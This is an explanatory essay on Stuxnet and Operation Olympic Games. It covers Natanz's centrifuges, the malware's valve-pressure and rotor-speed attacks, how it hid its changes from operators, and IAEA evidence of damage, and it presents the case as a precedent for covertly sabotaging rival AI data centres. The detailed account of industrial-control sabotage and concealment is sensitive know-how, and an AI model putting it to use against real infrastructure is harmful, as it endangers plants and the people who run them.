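# Stuxnet and Operation Olympic Games as a Precedent for Covert Sabotage of Rival AI Programs

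## Iran's enrichment programme, the sabotage campaign and the question for AI

Stuxnet is a family of malware built to disrupt the gas centrifuges at Natanz, then Iran's main uranium-enrichment plant. VirusBlokAda, a security company in Belarus, announced its discovery in the summer of 2010. The US security company Symantec said when it released its *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (2010) that it had begun investigating the malware on 13 July. On 1 June 2012, David Sanger of the *New York Times* reported that the United States and Israel had developed Stuxnet together in a secret campaign code-named Olympic Games. He relied on participants, most of whom he did not name. *Obama Order Sped Up Wave of Cyberattacks Against Iran* (D'Ascanio, 2015) reprints extracts from his article as a teaching case in international law. Neither government has officially admitted the operation.

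Sanger described Olympic Games as apparently the first time the United States had repeatedly used cyberweapons to cripple another country's infrastructure. Understanding what the saboteurs were trying to do, and why it is still hard to say how well it worked, requires some knowledge of the centrifuges.

### Enrichment and the centrifuge

Natural uranium is more than 99 percent uranium-238 and only 0.7 percent uranium-235, the isotope that can sustain a chain reaction. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. Nearly all commercial reactor fuel contains 3 to 5 percent, according to the US Office of Nuclear Energy's *Uranium Enrichment, Explained* (2025), while weapon-grade uranium contains more than 90 percent. The same centrifuges, rearranged, can produce either. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, in *Uranium Enrichment* (2021), estimates that a country that has reached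 20 percent has already done about nine tenths of the work needed for weapon-grade material. By then, most of the uranium-238 has been removed. Natural uranium has about 142 atoms of it for each atom of uranium-235, fuel at 3.5 percent has about 28, and uranium at 20 percent has only 4. A country with a plant for reactor fuel is therefore a good part of the way to a bomb, and nobody can tell from the machines alone whether it intends to continue.

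A gas centrifuge is a fast-spinning cylinder filled with uranium hexafluoride, a gaseous compound of uranium. The heavier molecules move toward the wall, the lighter ones stay nearer the centre, and scoops draw off the two streams. One machine changes the mixture only slightly, so engineers link many of them into a cascade. Centrifuges that share the same piping form a stage. Each stage passes its slightly enriched gas to the stage above and its depleted gas to the stage below, according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Iran's cascades had 164 centrifuges in 15 stages until 2012, with fresh gas entering at the tenth, according to *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013). Langner, a specialist in industrial control systems, compared the malware's code with photographs and footage of the plant.

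### Why the IR-1 broke

Iran's standard centrifuge in these years was the IR-1, based on a European design of the late 1960s or early 1970s that A. Q. Khan, the Pakistani nuclear trafficker, stole and later supplied to other countries. Its rotor consists of four aluminium tubes joined by three steel bellows. At the nominal rate of 1,064 revolutions a second, the rotor wall moves at 334 metres a second, and the aluminium breaks at roughly 440 to 450 metres a second. *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010) gives these figures and reports, citing officials, that Iran often ran the machines at 1,007 revolutions a second to reduce breakage. Even so, failures could reach ten percent a year, according to officials close to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors count centrifuges at Natanz.

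Langner suspects that Iran took a second precaution by lowering the gas pressure to spare the rotor walls. He thinks this is the likely reason the IR-1 delivered at best half of its theoretical output. He infers this from production figures, so it is less certain than the failure rate, but the two are consistent. In his view, the IR-1 was worth having because Iran could manufacture the machines faster than they crashed.

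The plant therefore had to keep running while parts of it broke. Each centrifuge had three fast-acting valves that could isolate it from its neighbours when it began to vibrate, and technicians then replaced it. But when several centrifuges in one stage are isolated, the gas pressure in that stage rises, which forces more gas into the remaining rotors and strains them. At room temperature, the gas turns solid at about 100 millibar. Iran's engineers therefore added an exhaust valve to every stage. When a sensor detected too much pressure, the valve opened and released gas into a dump system that other enrichment plants keep for emergencies. Langner argues that Iran could not have sustained enrichment without this protection system.

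Routine breakage also gave a saboteur cover. One architect of the early attacks told Sanger that the planners expected the Iranians to blame bad parts, bad engineering or incompetence. The same breakage makes it harder to measure the damage sabotage caused. Iran had 8,692 IR-1 centrifuges installed in November 2009, and at a breakage rate of ten percent a year it would have lost about 870 of them annually without any sabotage.

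### Controllers and the air gap

An industrial controller is a small computer that runs machinery. It reads sensors, follows a stored program and sends commands to motors and valves. At Natanz, Siemens S7-417 controllers managed the valves and pressure sensors, and each could serve up to six cascades, or 984 centrifuges. Engineers write the program on an ordinary computer and load it on to the controller. Operators in a control room watch screens that display data from the controllers.

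An intruder who rewrites a controller's program can change both what the machinery does and what its operators see. In *W32.Stuxnet Dossier*, Falliere, O Murchu and Chien (2011) identified Stuxnet's final goal as reprogramming the controllers and hiding the changes from the operators.

The control systems at Natanz had no outside connection. This physical separation from the internet, called an air gap, keeps out an intruder who works only from a distance, but people still carry laptops and memory sticks across it. Albright and colleagues reasoned that Stuxnet must have reached the controllers on a removable drive, possibly one that Natanz staff brought in without knowing what was on it.

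### From exposure to resumption

On 14 August 2002 the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exiled opposition group, held a press conference in Washington and named two secret nuclear sites, one of them at Natanz. Jeffrey Lewis, an arms-control scholar, thinks the group does not deserve the credit it usually gets for the discovery. His *NCRI Did Not Discover Natanz* (Arms Control Wonk, 2006) cites press reports from December 2002 that the United States had given the IAEA the site's coordinates about six months earlier, a date that the agency's head, Mohamed ElBaradei, confirmed. The exiles had also wrongly said that the plant was for fuel production. If Lewis is right, American intelligence was watching Natanz well before the public heard of it, and years before the sabotage reportedly began.

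Iran declared Natanz when ElBaradei visited in February 2003, describing a pilot plant for about 1,000 centrifuges and a commercial plant for more than 50,000. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT safeguards agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2003) found that Iran had broken its reporting duties, mainly over uranium it had imported in 1991. The report did not list the unannounced construction of Natanz among the failures. Under the rules in force until February 2003, Iran had to give the agency design information on a new plant only 180 days before nuclear material arrived there.

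Britain, France and Germany then pressed Iran to stop enrichment. The Congressional Research Service (2006) reports that the pilot plant started up in June 2003 and shut down after Iran suspended enrichment that December. A further agreement followed in November 2004. It is unclear how much the suspension slowed the programme. Hassan Rouhani, Iran's chief negotiator, later said Iran had accepted it only in areas where it had no technical problems, and Langner speculates that engineers used the interval to design the pressure controls.

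The talks ended in August 2005, when Iran restarted the plant that converts uranium into a form fit for enrichment, as Arms Control Today's *IAEA Raises New Questions on Iran Program* recounts. In January 2006 Iran began to remove the agency's seals at Natanz. It fed gas into a single centrifuge in February, then into groups of 10 and 20, and in March it completed a cascade of 164. On 13 April it declared an enrichment level of 3.6 percent, which samples that inspectors took five days later tended to confirm. ElBaradei described these events in a report to the Security Council, excerpted in the Acronym Institute's *IAEA Director-General report to the UN Security Council on Iran* (2006). He could account for all the nuclear material Iran had declared but could not rule out undeclared material, and he said the agency could reach no conclusion about Iran's future intentions. According to Sanger,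 President George W. Bush saw few good options that year, and Olympic Games grew out of that lack of options.

### The campaign in dates

The evidence for the dates in the table varies widely in quality. "Documented" means that a government, inspectorate, company or publisher recorded the event. Other dates come from the malware itself. Mikko Hyppönen of the security company F-Secure explained in *Stuxnet, Once Again* that Stuxnet logs the date and time of each infection, and Symantec's *Stuxnet 0.5*, a study of the oldest known version, also uses dates from the malware. A programmer can falsify a timestamp, and even a genuine one does not identify the programmer. The remaining dates come from officials who spoke to Sanger, mostly anonymously.

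| Date | Event | How it is known | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2005 | Iran restarts uranium conversion; talks with the three European states end | Documented | Arms Control Today |
| November 2005 | Earliest date at which the oldest known version could have begun operating | Inferred from code | Symantec |
| January 2006 | Iran starts removing seals at Natanz | Documented | IAEA |
| 2006 | Bush hears the proposal for a cyberweapon against Natanz | Reported by unnamed officials | D'Ascanio |
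| April 2006 | Iran declares enrichment to 3.6 percent | Documented | Acronym Institute |
| November 2007 | An unidentified person submits a sample to a malware-scanning service; nobody recognises it | Documented | Symantec |
| 2008 | First, small attacks on the centrifuges | Reported by unnamed officials | D'Ascanio |
| January 2009 | Bush urges Barack Obama to preserve the programme | Reported by unnamed officials | D'Ascanio |
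| June 2009 | Stuxnet infects the first of five targeted organisations with a presence in Iran | Inferred from code | Mikko |
| Late 2009 or early 2010 | Iran replaces about 1,000 centrifuges | Documented, but not the cause | Albright and colleagues |
| March to May 2010 | A further wave of infections at the targeted organisations | Inferred from code | Mikko |
| July 2010 | Symantec starts its investigation after the Belarusian find | Documented | Symantec |
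| Summer 2010 | Obama lets the attacks continue; a new version disables nearly 1,000 centrifuges | Reported by unnamed officials | D'Ascanio |
| November 2010 | Enrichment at Natanz halts for a time; Iran's president says that software harmed a "limited number" of centrifuges | Documented | Albright and colleagues |
| June 2012 | The *New York Times* publishes the name Olympic Games | Documented | D'Ascanio |

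Some of the entries conflict. The code is consistent with a start in November 2005, before the White House discussions that officials place in 2006 and before Iran had a working cascade at Natanz. That is only a possible start date, however, and preparatory work may have come before the president's approval. The dates given for the loss of about 1,000 centrifuges are harder to reconcile. Officials put the loss some weeks after the discovery of Stuxnet in the summer of 2010, while Albright and colleagues, working from inspectors' counts, put it at least several months before the discovery.

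### Covert action, espionage and open attack

US law defines covert action as government activity meant to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad without the government's role being apparent or publicly acknowledged. The definition excludes traditional military activity and activity whose main purpose is to collect intelligence. Each covert action requires the president's written approval, called a presidential finding.

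Espionage takes information and leaves the target working. An open attack does damage, and the attacker acknowledges it, as Israel did when it bombed Natanz in June 2025. Covert sabotage also does damage, but the state behind it stays silent or denies its part. If Sanger's informants are right, the planners of Olympic Games also wanted to hide that there had been an attack at all, hoping that the Iranians would see a run of accidents and never look for an attacker.

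Spying and sabotage can be hard to tell apart in practice. According to the article in D'Ascanio's extracts, the operation began with a piece of code called a beacon, which was to map how the computers at Natanz controlled the centrifuges. That alone is espionage, but the beacon also supplied the blueprint for the worm that followed. A defender who had found it could not have known whether it was there for spying or for sabotage. Michael Hayden, a former head of the CIA, said this was the first major cyberattack to destroy equipment, whereas earlier ones had affected only other computers.

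### Why writers on AI cite the case

An AI data centre houses the specialised chips on which AI models are trained and run. A training run is the long computation that produces a model, in which thousands of chips process large amounts of data, often for weeks or months, and gradually adjust the model's internal numbers. Some writers on AI strategy expect governments to see a rival's largest training runs much as Washington saw the cascades at Natanz, as steps toward a decisive capability, taken at an expensive site that an adversary can locate. Stuxnet interests these writers because it suggests that a state can slow such a project without bombing it. Under one thesis, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), states will deter bids for AI dominance by threatening this sort of sabotage. Data centres also physically resemble Natanz in that industrial controllers run their cooling and power equipment,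 and chips fail often enough in normal use that an induced fault might pass for an ordinary one.

Whether Olympic Games can support such arguments depends on matters its planners meant to keep secret. Who decided on the attack, and who had the chance to object? How did an operation designed to look like bad luck become known, and would it have become known if the malware had stayed inside Natanz? Who was held accountable, and was it for the sabotage, the spread of the code to computers around the world, or only for talking to reporters?

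## What the malware's code shows about the attack

Once copies of Stuxnet had spread beyond Iran, any laboratory that had one could take it apart and check others' findings without help from either government. Symantec's researchers and a three-person group led by Ralph Langner did most of the published analysis. The two teams were rivals and disagreed on some points, so their findings are more credible where they agree.

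### Working back from the samples

Researchers at first thought Stuxnet was a spying tool. It searched each infected computer for the Siemens software that engineers use to program industrial controllers, which looked like an attempt to steal the designs of industrial plants. Kim Zetter, a journalist who wrote a book on Stuxnet, described the mistake in testimony that the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Fully Operational* (2026) reprints. The researchers corrected their mistake by reverse engineering Stuxnet, or reconstructing the program's logic from its machine code.

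Reverse engineering reveals which commands a program sends, but not always what machinery receives them. A controller refers to a motor or a valve by a number, so the analysts had to work out which equipment the numbers referred to. Langner's team announced on 16 September 2010 that the target was Iran's nuclear programme, but by Langner's account the claim met with months of disbelief. In February 2011, the summary of Symantec's *Stuxnet Dossier* still gave a gas pipeline or a power plant as examples of possible targets, although a later chapter mentions centrifuges.

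Stuxnet's infection log also helped, since each copy recorded every computer it had passed through. The log was of little use while analysts had only a few copies, according to Symantec's *Updated W32.Stuxnet Dossier Available*. By February 2011 the company had 3,280 copies, and it traced about 12,000 infections back to ten initial infections at the five targeted organisations. At one organisation, the same memory stick infected three computers, two of them 17 seconds apart.

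Researchers took longer to work out the order in which the attackers had written their versions. The copies found in 2010 contained a working attack on rotor speed and a second attack, on a larger Siemens controller, that could not run because a piece of it was missing. Symantec judged in 2011 that the second attack was unfinished. Langner's team first assumed that the two attacks ran together, and then that the simple attack on rotor speed had come before the complex second one. Both teams were wrong, as Symantec found when it eventually recognised the unexplained sample from November 2007 as an earlier version, which it numbered 0.5. That version contained a working copy of the second attack, so the incomplete code in the 2010 copies was left over from it. Langner thinks that without the later, more conspicuous versions, researchers might never have found the first one.

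### A built-in description of one plant

Before doing any damage, Stuxnet checked whether the equipment around it matched a description built into its code. The later versions looked for a Siemens S7-315 controller connected to at least 33 frequency converters, which set a motor's speed by controlling the frequency of its electric current. The converters had to be made by Vacon in Finland or Fararo Paya in Tehran, and the motors had to be running at between 807 and 1,210 hertz. In an IR-1 centrifuge, one hertz corresponds to one rotor revolution per second.

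Two other numbers in the code suggest that the target was the IR-1. After one of its attacks, Stuxnet returned the motors to 1,064 hertz, the IR-1's nominal speed. Albright and colleagues had heard that figure from a government official in mid-2008, so they did not derive it from the malware. The highest speed Stuxnet commanded was 1,410 hertz. At that speed the rotor wall would move at 443 metres a second, which is within the narrow range where the aluminium fails.

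Version 0.5 described its target in much more detail. It read the labels engineers had assigned to individual valves and sensors, and accepted only labels for modules A21 to A28, each with up to 18 cascades. Every cascade had to have 15 stages and 164 centrifuges, with a specific number in each stage, from 2 at one end to 24 in the tenth. Symantec found that this matched public descriptions of Natanz, where the known modules included A24, A26 and A28. It is very unlikely that another plant would match all these details by chance.

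The identification of Natanz as the target remains incomplete because Albright and colleagues could not confirm that the plant used either of the two makes of converter. Iran had not declared which ones it had, and officials close to the IAEA said the agency did not know. If Natanz was the target, Stuxnet's developers knew things about the plant that its inspectors did not. Langner reached a similar view from the way version 0.5 handled the pressure sensors. He wrote that whoever supplied the intelligence might also know "the favorite pizza toppings of the local head of engineering". The code does not show how the developers learned these details. Symantec suggested an insider or an earlier piece of malware, and earlier malware would fit the beacon that Sanger's informants described.

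### The early version: valves and pressure

Version 0.5 attacked the protection system that let Natanz keep enriching while its centrifuges broke. Symantec's account of the steps runs as follows.

1. Stuxnet waited until the plant was running steadily, which could take about 30 days. At least one cascade had to have operated for more than 35 days, or all of them together for more than 297.
2. It recorded the readings from the sensors and valves once a second for 21 seconds.
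3. It picked six of the 18 cascades and closed the valves on 110 of the 164 centrifuges in each. It left the tenth stage open, where fresh gas enters, and shut the stages at both ends completely. Gas kept flowing in and could not get out.
4. It waited until the pressure near the feed point exceeded five times the expected value, or until a time limit of about two hours.
5. It changed the settings of other valves, blocked all further changes for about seven minutes, and then went back to waiting.

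From the third step on, Stuxnet fed the 21 seconds of recorded readings in a loop to the controller's legitimate program, and through it to the control room screens, so the operators would have seen a plant running normally. The program kept running, but its commands no longer reached the valves. Langner published the finding about prerecorded readings on 15 November 2010 (Langner, 2011), and Symantec confirmed it the following February.

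Within most stages, Stuxnet picked a starting centrifuge at random and closed the valves on the next ones in order. An engineer who noticed centrifuges shutting off would therefore not have found the same ones failing each time.

The two teams disagree about what happened to the exhaust valves, which Iran had added to release excess pressure. Langner concluded that they stayed closed because Stuxnet falsified the calibration of the pressure sensors, so the devices controlling the valves read any pressure as normal. He called this an assumption and said some uncertainty remained. Symantec concluded that Stuxnet opened most of the plant's auxiliary valves toward the end of the attack, a group that includes the valves on the stages. In both accounts, pressure rises in the centrifuges while the operators see nothing wrong.

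The code gives mixed evidence about how much damage the attackers wanted to do. Symantec wrote that five times the normal pressure could do significant harm and might even turn the gas solid. Langner thinks the attackers took care to avoid solidifying the gas, because that would have wrecked hundreds of centrifuges per controller at once, and Iran's engineers would have found the cause fairly easily from the wreckage. He points out that the code closely monitored the pressure and the state of the centrifuges, which would have been unnecessary if the aim was to destroy as many as possible. He thinks the attack was meant to strain the rotors so that they would break early, often after the attack had ended. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013) adds that Stuxnet attacked only a third of the cascades in a module, perhaps so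 that the losses would not make the operator suspicious. These features favour Langner's reading, but the high pressure threshold fits it poorly, and the code does not show how far the pressure would have risen.

The attack was also fragile. It depended on so many details of the plant that a small change could make it useless, and a mistake could crash the controller's program and alert the Iranians. Iran later changed the number of centrifuges and stages in its cascades, and Langner argues that the attackers must have expected this.

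### The later versions: rotor speed

The versions that appeared from June 2009 took over the smaller controllers, one for each cascade, that set the speed of the centrifuges, and did not tamper with the valves.

Here too, the malware waited before attacking. It counted up to 60 readings a minute that showed the motors running in the expected range, and stopped waiting when the total reached 2,299,104. The count started at 1,187,136, so the first wait was at least (2,299,104 − 1,187,136) ÷ 60 = 18,533 minutes, or almost 13 days. After each attack the count restarted from zero, so the next wait was at least 2,299,104 ÷ 60 = 38,318 minutes, or nearly 27 days. The waits were longer if the cascade was idle for part of the time.

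Two hours after the count was complete, Stuxnet commanded the converters to raise the speed toward 1,410 hertz. After 15 minutes the plant went back to normal operation. About 27 days later, Stuxnet commanded the converters to reduce the speed to 2 hertz, almost a standstill, and then return it to 1,064 hertz. This second attack lasted 50 minutes. After another 27 days, the cycle started over.

A full cycle thus contained 65 minutes of sabotage in about 54 days, or roughly one minute in every 1,200. An engineer who checked a rotor's speed at a random moment would almost certainly have found it normal. Routine breakage at the plant also helped hide the sabotage. At a failure rate of ten percent a year, a cascade of 164 centrifuges loses two or three in any 54 days without sabotage, and a few more would not have stood out. A mass failure would have stood out, and it is uncertain whether the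 speed attack could avoid one.

The rotors may not have reached the attack's top speed, because a heavy rotor cannot change speed at once. The code set the Vacon converters to accelerate by 0.3525 hertz a second, which adds about 317 hertz over 15 minutes. Albright and colleagues calculated that a rotor starting at 1,064 hertz would reach 1,381, and one starting at 1,007, where Iran often ran its machines, would reach 1,324. Their walls would then be moving at about 434 and 416 metres a second, just below the range where the metal is certain to fail. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Stuxnet Worm Targets Automated Systems for Frequency Converters* had already raised the possibility that the attack was too short.

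A rotor can also break at lower speeds, because it vibrates strongly at certain critical speeds. The IR-1 normally runs above several of these. Langner expected the slow-down to cause damage this way, since a rotor that almost stops and then speeds up again has to pass through them twice. Albright and colleagues doubted that the rotor would come close to stopping. They thought its speed might fall by less than 200 revolutions a second in the time available, which would leave it turning at more than 800 revolutions a second, above any lower critical speeds. But they noted that the speed-up might take the rotor to another critical speed and break it. Nobody can tell from the code how many rotors a single attack would break without testing a real centrifuge.

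Langner thinks the attackers meant the speed attack, like the valve attack, to wear out centrifuges rather than destroy many at once. Stuxnet left the protection system running during the speed attack, so centrifuges that cracked would have shut down as usual. The attackers could have disabled that system with a small piece of the code they had already written for the valve attack. Langner also saw little to gain from destroying many centrifuges at once. In the summer of 2010 Iran was running about 4,000 and had another 5,000 in reserve, and Pakistan had gone on to build a bomb after an earthquake destroyed some 4,000 of its centrifuges in 1981. Slow, unexplained losses would also make Iran's engineers doubt their own competence, as one of the planners also told Sanger.

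The published code is consistent with this argument but does not prove it. Albright and colleagues observed that alternating attacks a month apart look more like disruption than quick destruction. They also noted that Symantec had found nothing in Stuxnet that would stop the plant from emptying its centrifuges of gas in an emergency. But in late 2010 analysts had still not deciphered part of the speed-up attack or the version of the commands meant for the Iranian converters.

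### What the operators saw

According to Langner, Stuxnet showed operators recorded readings only during the valve attack, though many accounts describe them watching a recording while their centrifuges broke apart. During the speed attack, he wrote, Stuxnet suspended the controller's normal program. The control-room software reads the speed from the controller's memory, which the suspended program no longer updated, so the display kept showing the last normal value. An unchanging number would have looked right because rotor speed is constant in normal operation.

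Symantec's dossier, by contrast, reports that Stuxnet stored earlier speed readings and played them back to the monitoring software during the attack. The two findings may concern different machines, since Langner was describing the small controller, while Symantec was describing playback on the infected Windows computers that communicated with it. Both teams agree that the screens would have shown normal speeds. It is less clear that anyone was looking at them, because Langner searched photographs and footage of the control rooms and could not find the Siemens monitoring software that Stuxnet was built to deceive, though he allows that it may have run on panels elsewhere in the plant.

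Stuxnet also hid its changes from engineers. If someone used an infected computer to inspect a controller's program, the malware returned a clean copy. It also suspended a routine that runs every tenth of a second and may have handled emergency shutdown. Symantec warned that operators who realised something was wrong might have been unable to stop the machines safely.

The later versions of Stuxnet were easier to catch than version 0.5. They suspended a control program for up to 50 minutes, a crude method that Langner thinks an experienced engineer would eventually have noticed. Infected computers also queried the controllers every five seconds, and his laboratory spotted the traffic within hours. When one controller finished its wait, Stuxnet made the others on the same network attack at the same time. If hundreds of rotors slowed almost to a stop together, people in the hall could have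 heard it, provided they had taken off their ear protection. Langner concludes that by 2009 the attackers had become less worried about discovery.

### How the versions spread

| Version | Date | Part of the plant attacked | Ways to spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | In circulation by November 2007; set to stop spreading on 4 July 2009 | Valves and gas pressure | Siemens project files, shared by hand or carried on memory sticks |
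| 1.001 | Compiled 22 June 2009 | Rotor speed | Project files, memory sticks that start a program automatically, shared folders, two Windows network flaws, Siemens monitoring servers |
| 1.100 | Compiled 1 March 2010 | Rotor speed | As in 1.001, but a flaw in Windows shortcuts replaces the automatic start |
| 1.101 | Compiled 14 April 2010 | Rotor speed | Almost the same as 1.100 |

The table is based on the two Symantec reports. "Compiled" means that the source code was turned into a program a computer can run. The dates suggest a planned handover, since the first version that targeted centrifuge speed was compiled twelve days before version 0.5 stopped spreading.

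Version 0.5 spread only through project files, the folders in which engineers keep a controller's program. Someone had to pass the folder on and someone else had to open it with the Siemens software, which kept the malware within a small group of professionals. The later versions could infect ordinary Windows computers that had no Siemens software. Langner suggests two possible reasons for the change. The attackers may have lost their means of reaching the laptops of authorised staff, or the speed controls may have been installed by outside companies to which the attackers had no access. The attackers would then have reached the plant through contractors, who had weaker security than the plant and legitimate reasons to connect their laptops to its machinery. Symantec's log supports an indirect route, since the first infections it could trace were at the five outside organisations.

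The attackers limited how Stuxnet could spread. It erased itself from a memory stick after three infections, and it moved only between computers that shared a network or exchanged memory sticks, whereas a common worm sends itself to random internet addresses. But the infected organisations had partners, whose networks had further partners, and the 12,000 infections that Symantec traced came from 1,800 computer domains. By 29 September 2010 Symantec had counted about 100,000 infected computers, some 60 percent of them in Iran. That count covers only machines that contacted the attackers' servers. Zetter told Congress that the total ran to millions and that nobody knows the exact figure.

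Stuxnet could spread widely and still have a narrow target because it checked for the right plant only after it reached a controller. In almost every case, the check stopped the sabotage. It could not come earlier, because the attackers did not know which laptop would one day be connected to a controller at Natanz. Symantec thought that self-replication may have been necessary for this reason, but it still called the infections outside the target collateral damage. The check was also incomplete, because later versions could copy parts of the disabled valve attack to S7-417 controllers without looking for signs of Natanz. These parts never ran, but Symantec warned that in an unlucky case Stuxnet could overwrite three values in another plant's controller and disturb its operation.

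The attackers also had little control over Stuxnet once they had released it. Infected computers could fetch updates from the attackers' servers and pass them to others on the same network, so one memory stick could carry a new version across the air gap to a whole group of machines. But Langner found no command that would switch off the sabotage in a controller that was already infected. After Iran cut the connection to the servers in August 2010, the attackers could have called off the attack only by warning the Iranians.

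### Dates, skill and authorship

The target is the most secure finding from the code, because several independent details match Natanz. The compile times of the later versions also appear reliable, since they agree with the order of the version numbers and with the first logged infection, which followed compilation by only 12 hours. Version 0.5 is harder to date. Most of its compile times fall around 2001, and Symantec considers them unreliable. In November 2005 the attackers registered the internet addresses that this version used to contact them, which they disguised as the site of an advertising agency, but the registration date does not show when they wrote the code.

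Symantec thought that the final version might have taken five to ten core developers six months, plus managers and testers, but labelled its whole account of the preparations as speculation. The later versions exploited four flaws that Microsoft had not yet fixed and carried digital signatures stolen from two hardware companies, so they passed for legitimate software. Langner puts more weight on testing. Changes in pressure and speed affect an empty centrifuge very differently from a full one, so he thinks the attackers must have had a working cascade of IR-1 machines filled with real uranium hexafluoride. Few organisations other than states could build one. This is probably the best technical argument that a state was involved, though it does not identify the state.

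Code is easier to link to another program than to a person. Symantec found that version 0.5 and the later versions were built on software foundations different enough to suggest separate groups of developers. *W32.Duqu*, by Chien, OMurchu and Falliere, concludes that the spying program Duqu, which came to light in 2011, was written by the same people as Stuxnet or by people with access to Stuxnet's source code. The code can't settle which, because programmers can share or lose their source code. Langner places the newcomers of 2009 in Maryland, where the US National Security Agency has its headquarters, but nothing he reports from the code gives a location. The code also doesn't show how the decision to attack was made or who approved it.

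The code also does not record the attack's results. It contains the commands Stuxnet would send to valves and motors, but nobody outside Iran knows how many controllers received them. Symantec said it was unclear whether version 0.5 had succeeded, and took the later change of method as a sign that it had not fully met the attackers' goals. Langner thought it equally possible that someone had simply wanted to try something new. Only evidence from the plant, especially the inspectors' counts of centrifuges, can show whether machines broke in unusual numbers. Langner concedes that even the trouble recorded there in 2009 could in theory have been caused by something other than Stuxnet.

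## What inspection records show about damage, delay and cost

IAEA inspectors kept visiting Natanz throughout the reported sabotage campaign, and the agency reported each quarter how many cascades were installed and how many were enriching uranium. The inspectors were there to track nuclear material, not to look for malware. They recorded the heaviest losses months before Stuxnet became public, so news of it could not have influenced those figures.

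The agency also had cameras at the plant's doors, and inspectors examined the equipment going in and out. According to Warrick's *Washington Post* article *Iran Nuclear Facility Recovers From Cyberattack*, the footage showed workers removing broken equipment over about six months from late 2009, and hundreds of new centrifuges arriving as replacements.

### How analysts arrived at 1,000 machines

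An inspector could find a cascade in one of four states: enriching, with gas flowing through it; under vacuum, with its centrifuges usually spinning but empty; installed but idle; or with its centrifuges disconnected by Iran. Albright and colleagues compiled the number of cascades in each state from the agency's reports. The table converts these numbers into centrifuges, at 164 per cascade, and counts a centrifuge as connected unless Iran had disconnected or was emptying its cascade.

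| Inspection date | Machines connected | Machines enriching | Machines in disconnected or emptied cascades | Output of low-enriched uranium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 August 2009 | 8,200 to 8,364 | 4,592 | 0 | Not described |
| 2 November 2009 | 8,692 | 3,936 | 0 | Lower than in the next quarter |
| 31 January 2010 | 6,724 | 3,772 | 2,132 | Significantly higher |
| 24 May 2010 | 7,708 | 3,936 | 1,148 | Steady |
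| 28 August 2010 | 7,872 | 3,772 | 984 | Steady |
| November 2010 | No breakdown by module | About 4,800 | No breakdown by module | Higher |

Albright and colleagues graphed the uranium output without printing the values, so the last column shows only the direction of change. Their entries for one module in August 2010 add up to 24 cascades, but the module had only 18. Six apparently appear twice, and the table lists them as disconnected. The output entry for November 2010 comes from the Institute for Science and International Security's *IAEA Iran Safeguards Report* (2010).

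Most of the trouble was in module A26, the second of three that Iran had built. In June 2009, 12 of its 18 cascades were enriching and the other six were under vacuum. Ten were enriching in August and six in November. Iran then disconnected 11 of the 18 before the end of January 2010. The first module, A24, had at least 17 of its 18 cascades enriching at every inspection.

Eleven cascades contain 1,804 centrifuges, so the figure of 1,000 does not come directly from this count. Iran could disconnect a whole cascade without replacing every machine in it. Albright and colleagues estimated that Iran had decommissioned and replaced about 1,000 centrifuges, and inferred that these had broken. Two European diplomats with access to the agency's files gave Warrick a similar figure, 900 to 1,000. The two estimates may not be independent, since Albright and colleagues also spoke to officials close to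 the agency. Zetter (2011) mentions later estimates of 1,000 to 2,000.

Some of these machines would have broken anyway. At a failure rate of ten percent a year, about 435 of 8,692 centrifuges would fail in six months. If Iran lost 1,000 over the six months that Warrick describes, that was about 565 more than normal. If it lost them all between the November and January inspections, the normal number would be about 215 and the excess about 785. The excess would be larger if the ten percent applied only to spinning machines, since about a third of the centrifuges in place in November were idle.

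On the other hand, some of the machines that Iran removed may not have broken. By the end of January, Iran had emptied one cascade in the third module, A28, and was emptying another. The two cascades had held 328 centrifuges. Neither inspection in the second half of 2009 had found any cascade in that module under vacuum, let alone enriching, and Stuxnet's attack on rotor speed could not break centrifuges that were not spinning. Iran may have wanted these machines as spares for A26, or it may have found faults in them. If the 1,000 includes them, Stuxnet broke fewer centrifuges than that figure suggests.

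### Other explanations for the losses

Inspectors examined the removed machines but could not work out why they had failed. Zetter explains that they officially had no right to ask, because their mandate covered nuclear material, not equipment failures. Iranian officials told the agency that they were replacing machines that had stood idle for several months and needed refurbishing. The counts partly support this explanation, since 12 cascades in A26 were running without gas in November 2009, but it does not explain why Iran had stopped feeding them gas.

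Bad manufacturing is the main alternative explanation to sabotage. Albright and colleagues thought it would be unusual, though not impossible, for Iran to build its second module, A26, worse than its first, A24. They also saw no reason why badly made machines would take so long to fail, when Iran had been installing them since early 2008. They considered whether A24 might have run better because its centrifuges came from A. Q. Khan's network, which would make A26 the first module built from Iranian parts. But Pakistan and Iran had acknowledged that the network supplied only 500 machines, and A24 held almost 3,000. Albright and colleagues knew of no evidence that the network had delivered the rest.

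If Stuxnet caused the losses, it is unclear why A24 escaped. Iran may have replaced broken machines there so fast that inspectors never saw a gap. The module may also have had different controllers, or too few of the frequency converters that Stuxnet checked for. Iran had bought converters from several countries, including Germany and Turkey, and changed suppliers several times, so A24 may have had another make. *Israel Tests on Worm Called Crucial in Iran Nuclear Delay*, in the *New York Times*, described the same uneven pattern, with some of Iran's operations stopped while others survived.

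The timing of Stuxnet fits the winter losses better than the earlier decline. The first known version that attacked rotor speed dates from 22 June 2009, and Albright and colleagues thought it could have taken months to reach the controllers, so it is unlikely to explain why A26 had fewer cascades enriching by 12 August. The older version, which attacked the valves, might explain it, because the Institute for Science and International Security believes this attack was active by late 2007, but an ordinary fault might explain it too. In November 2010 Ali Akbar Salehi, then head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, said Westerners had sent a virus to the country's nuclear sites "one year and several months ago". That would be about mid-2009, early enough for the winter losses, although Salehi also claimed Iran had caught the virus before it did any harm.

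Albright and colleagues called Stuxnet "a reasonable explanation" for the damage to A26 and said that questions remained. The counts show an unusual loss at a time when the malware could have caused it, but confirming the cause would require controller logs or an examination of the wreckage.

### The conflict over dates

Sanger's informants placed the loss of nearly 1,000 centrifuges in the summer of 2010, at least five months later than the inspection record does.

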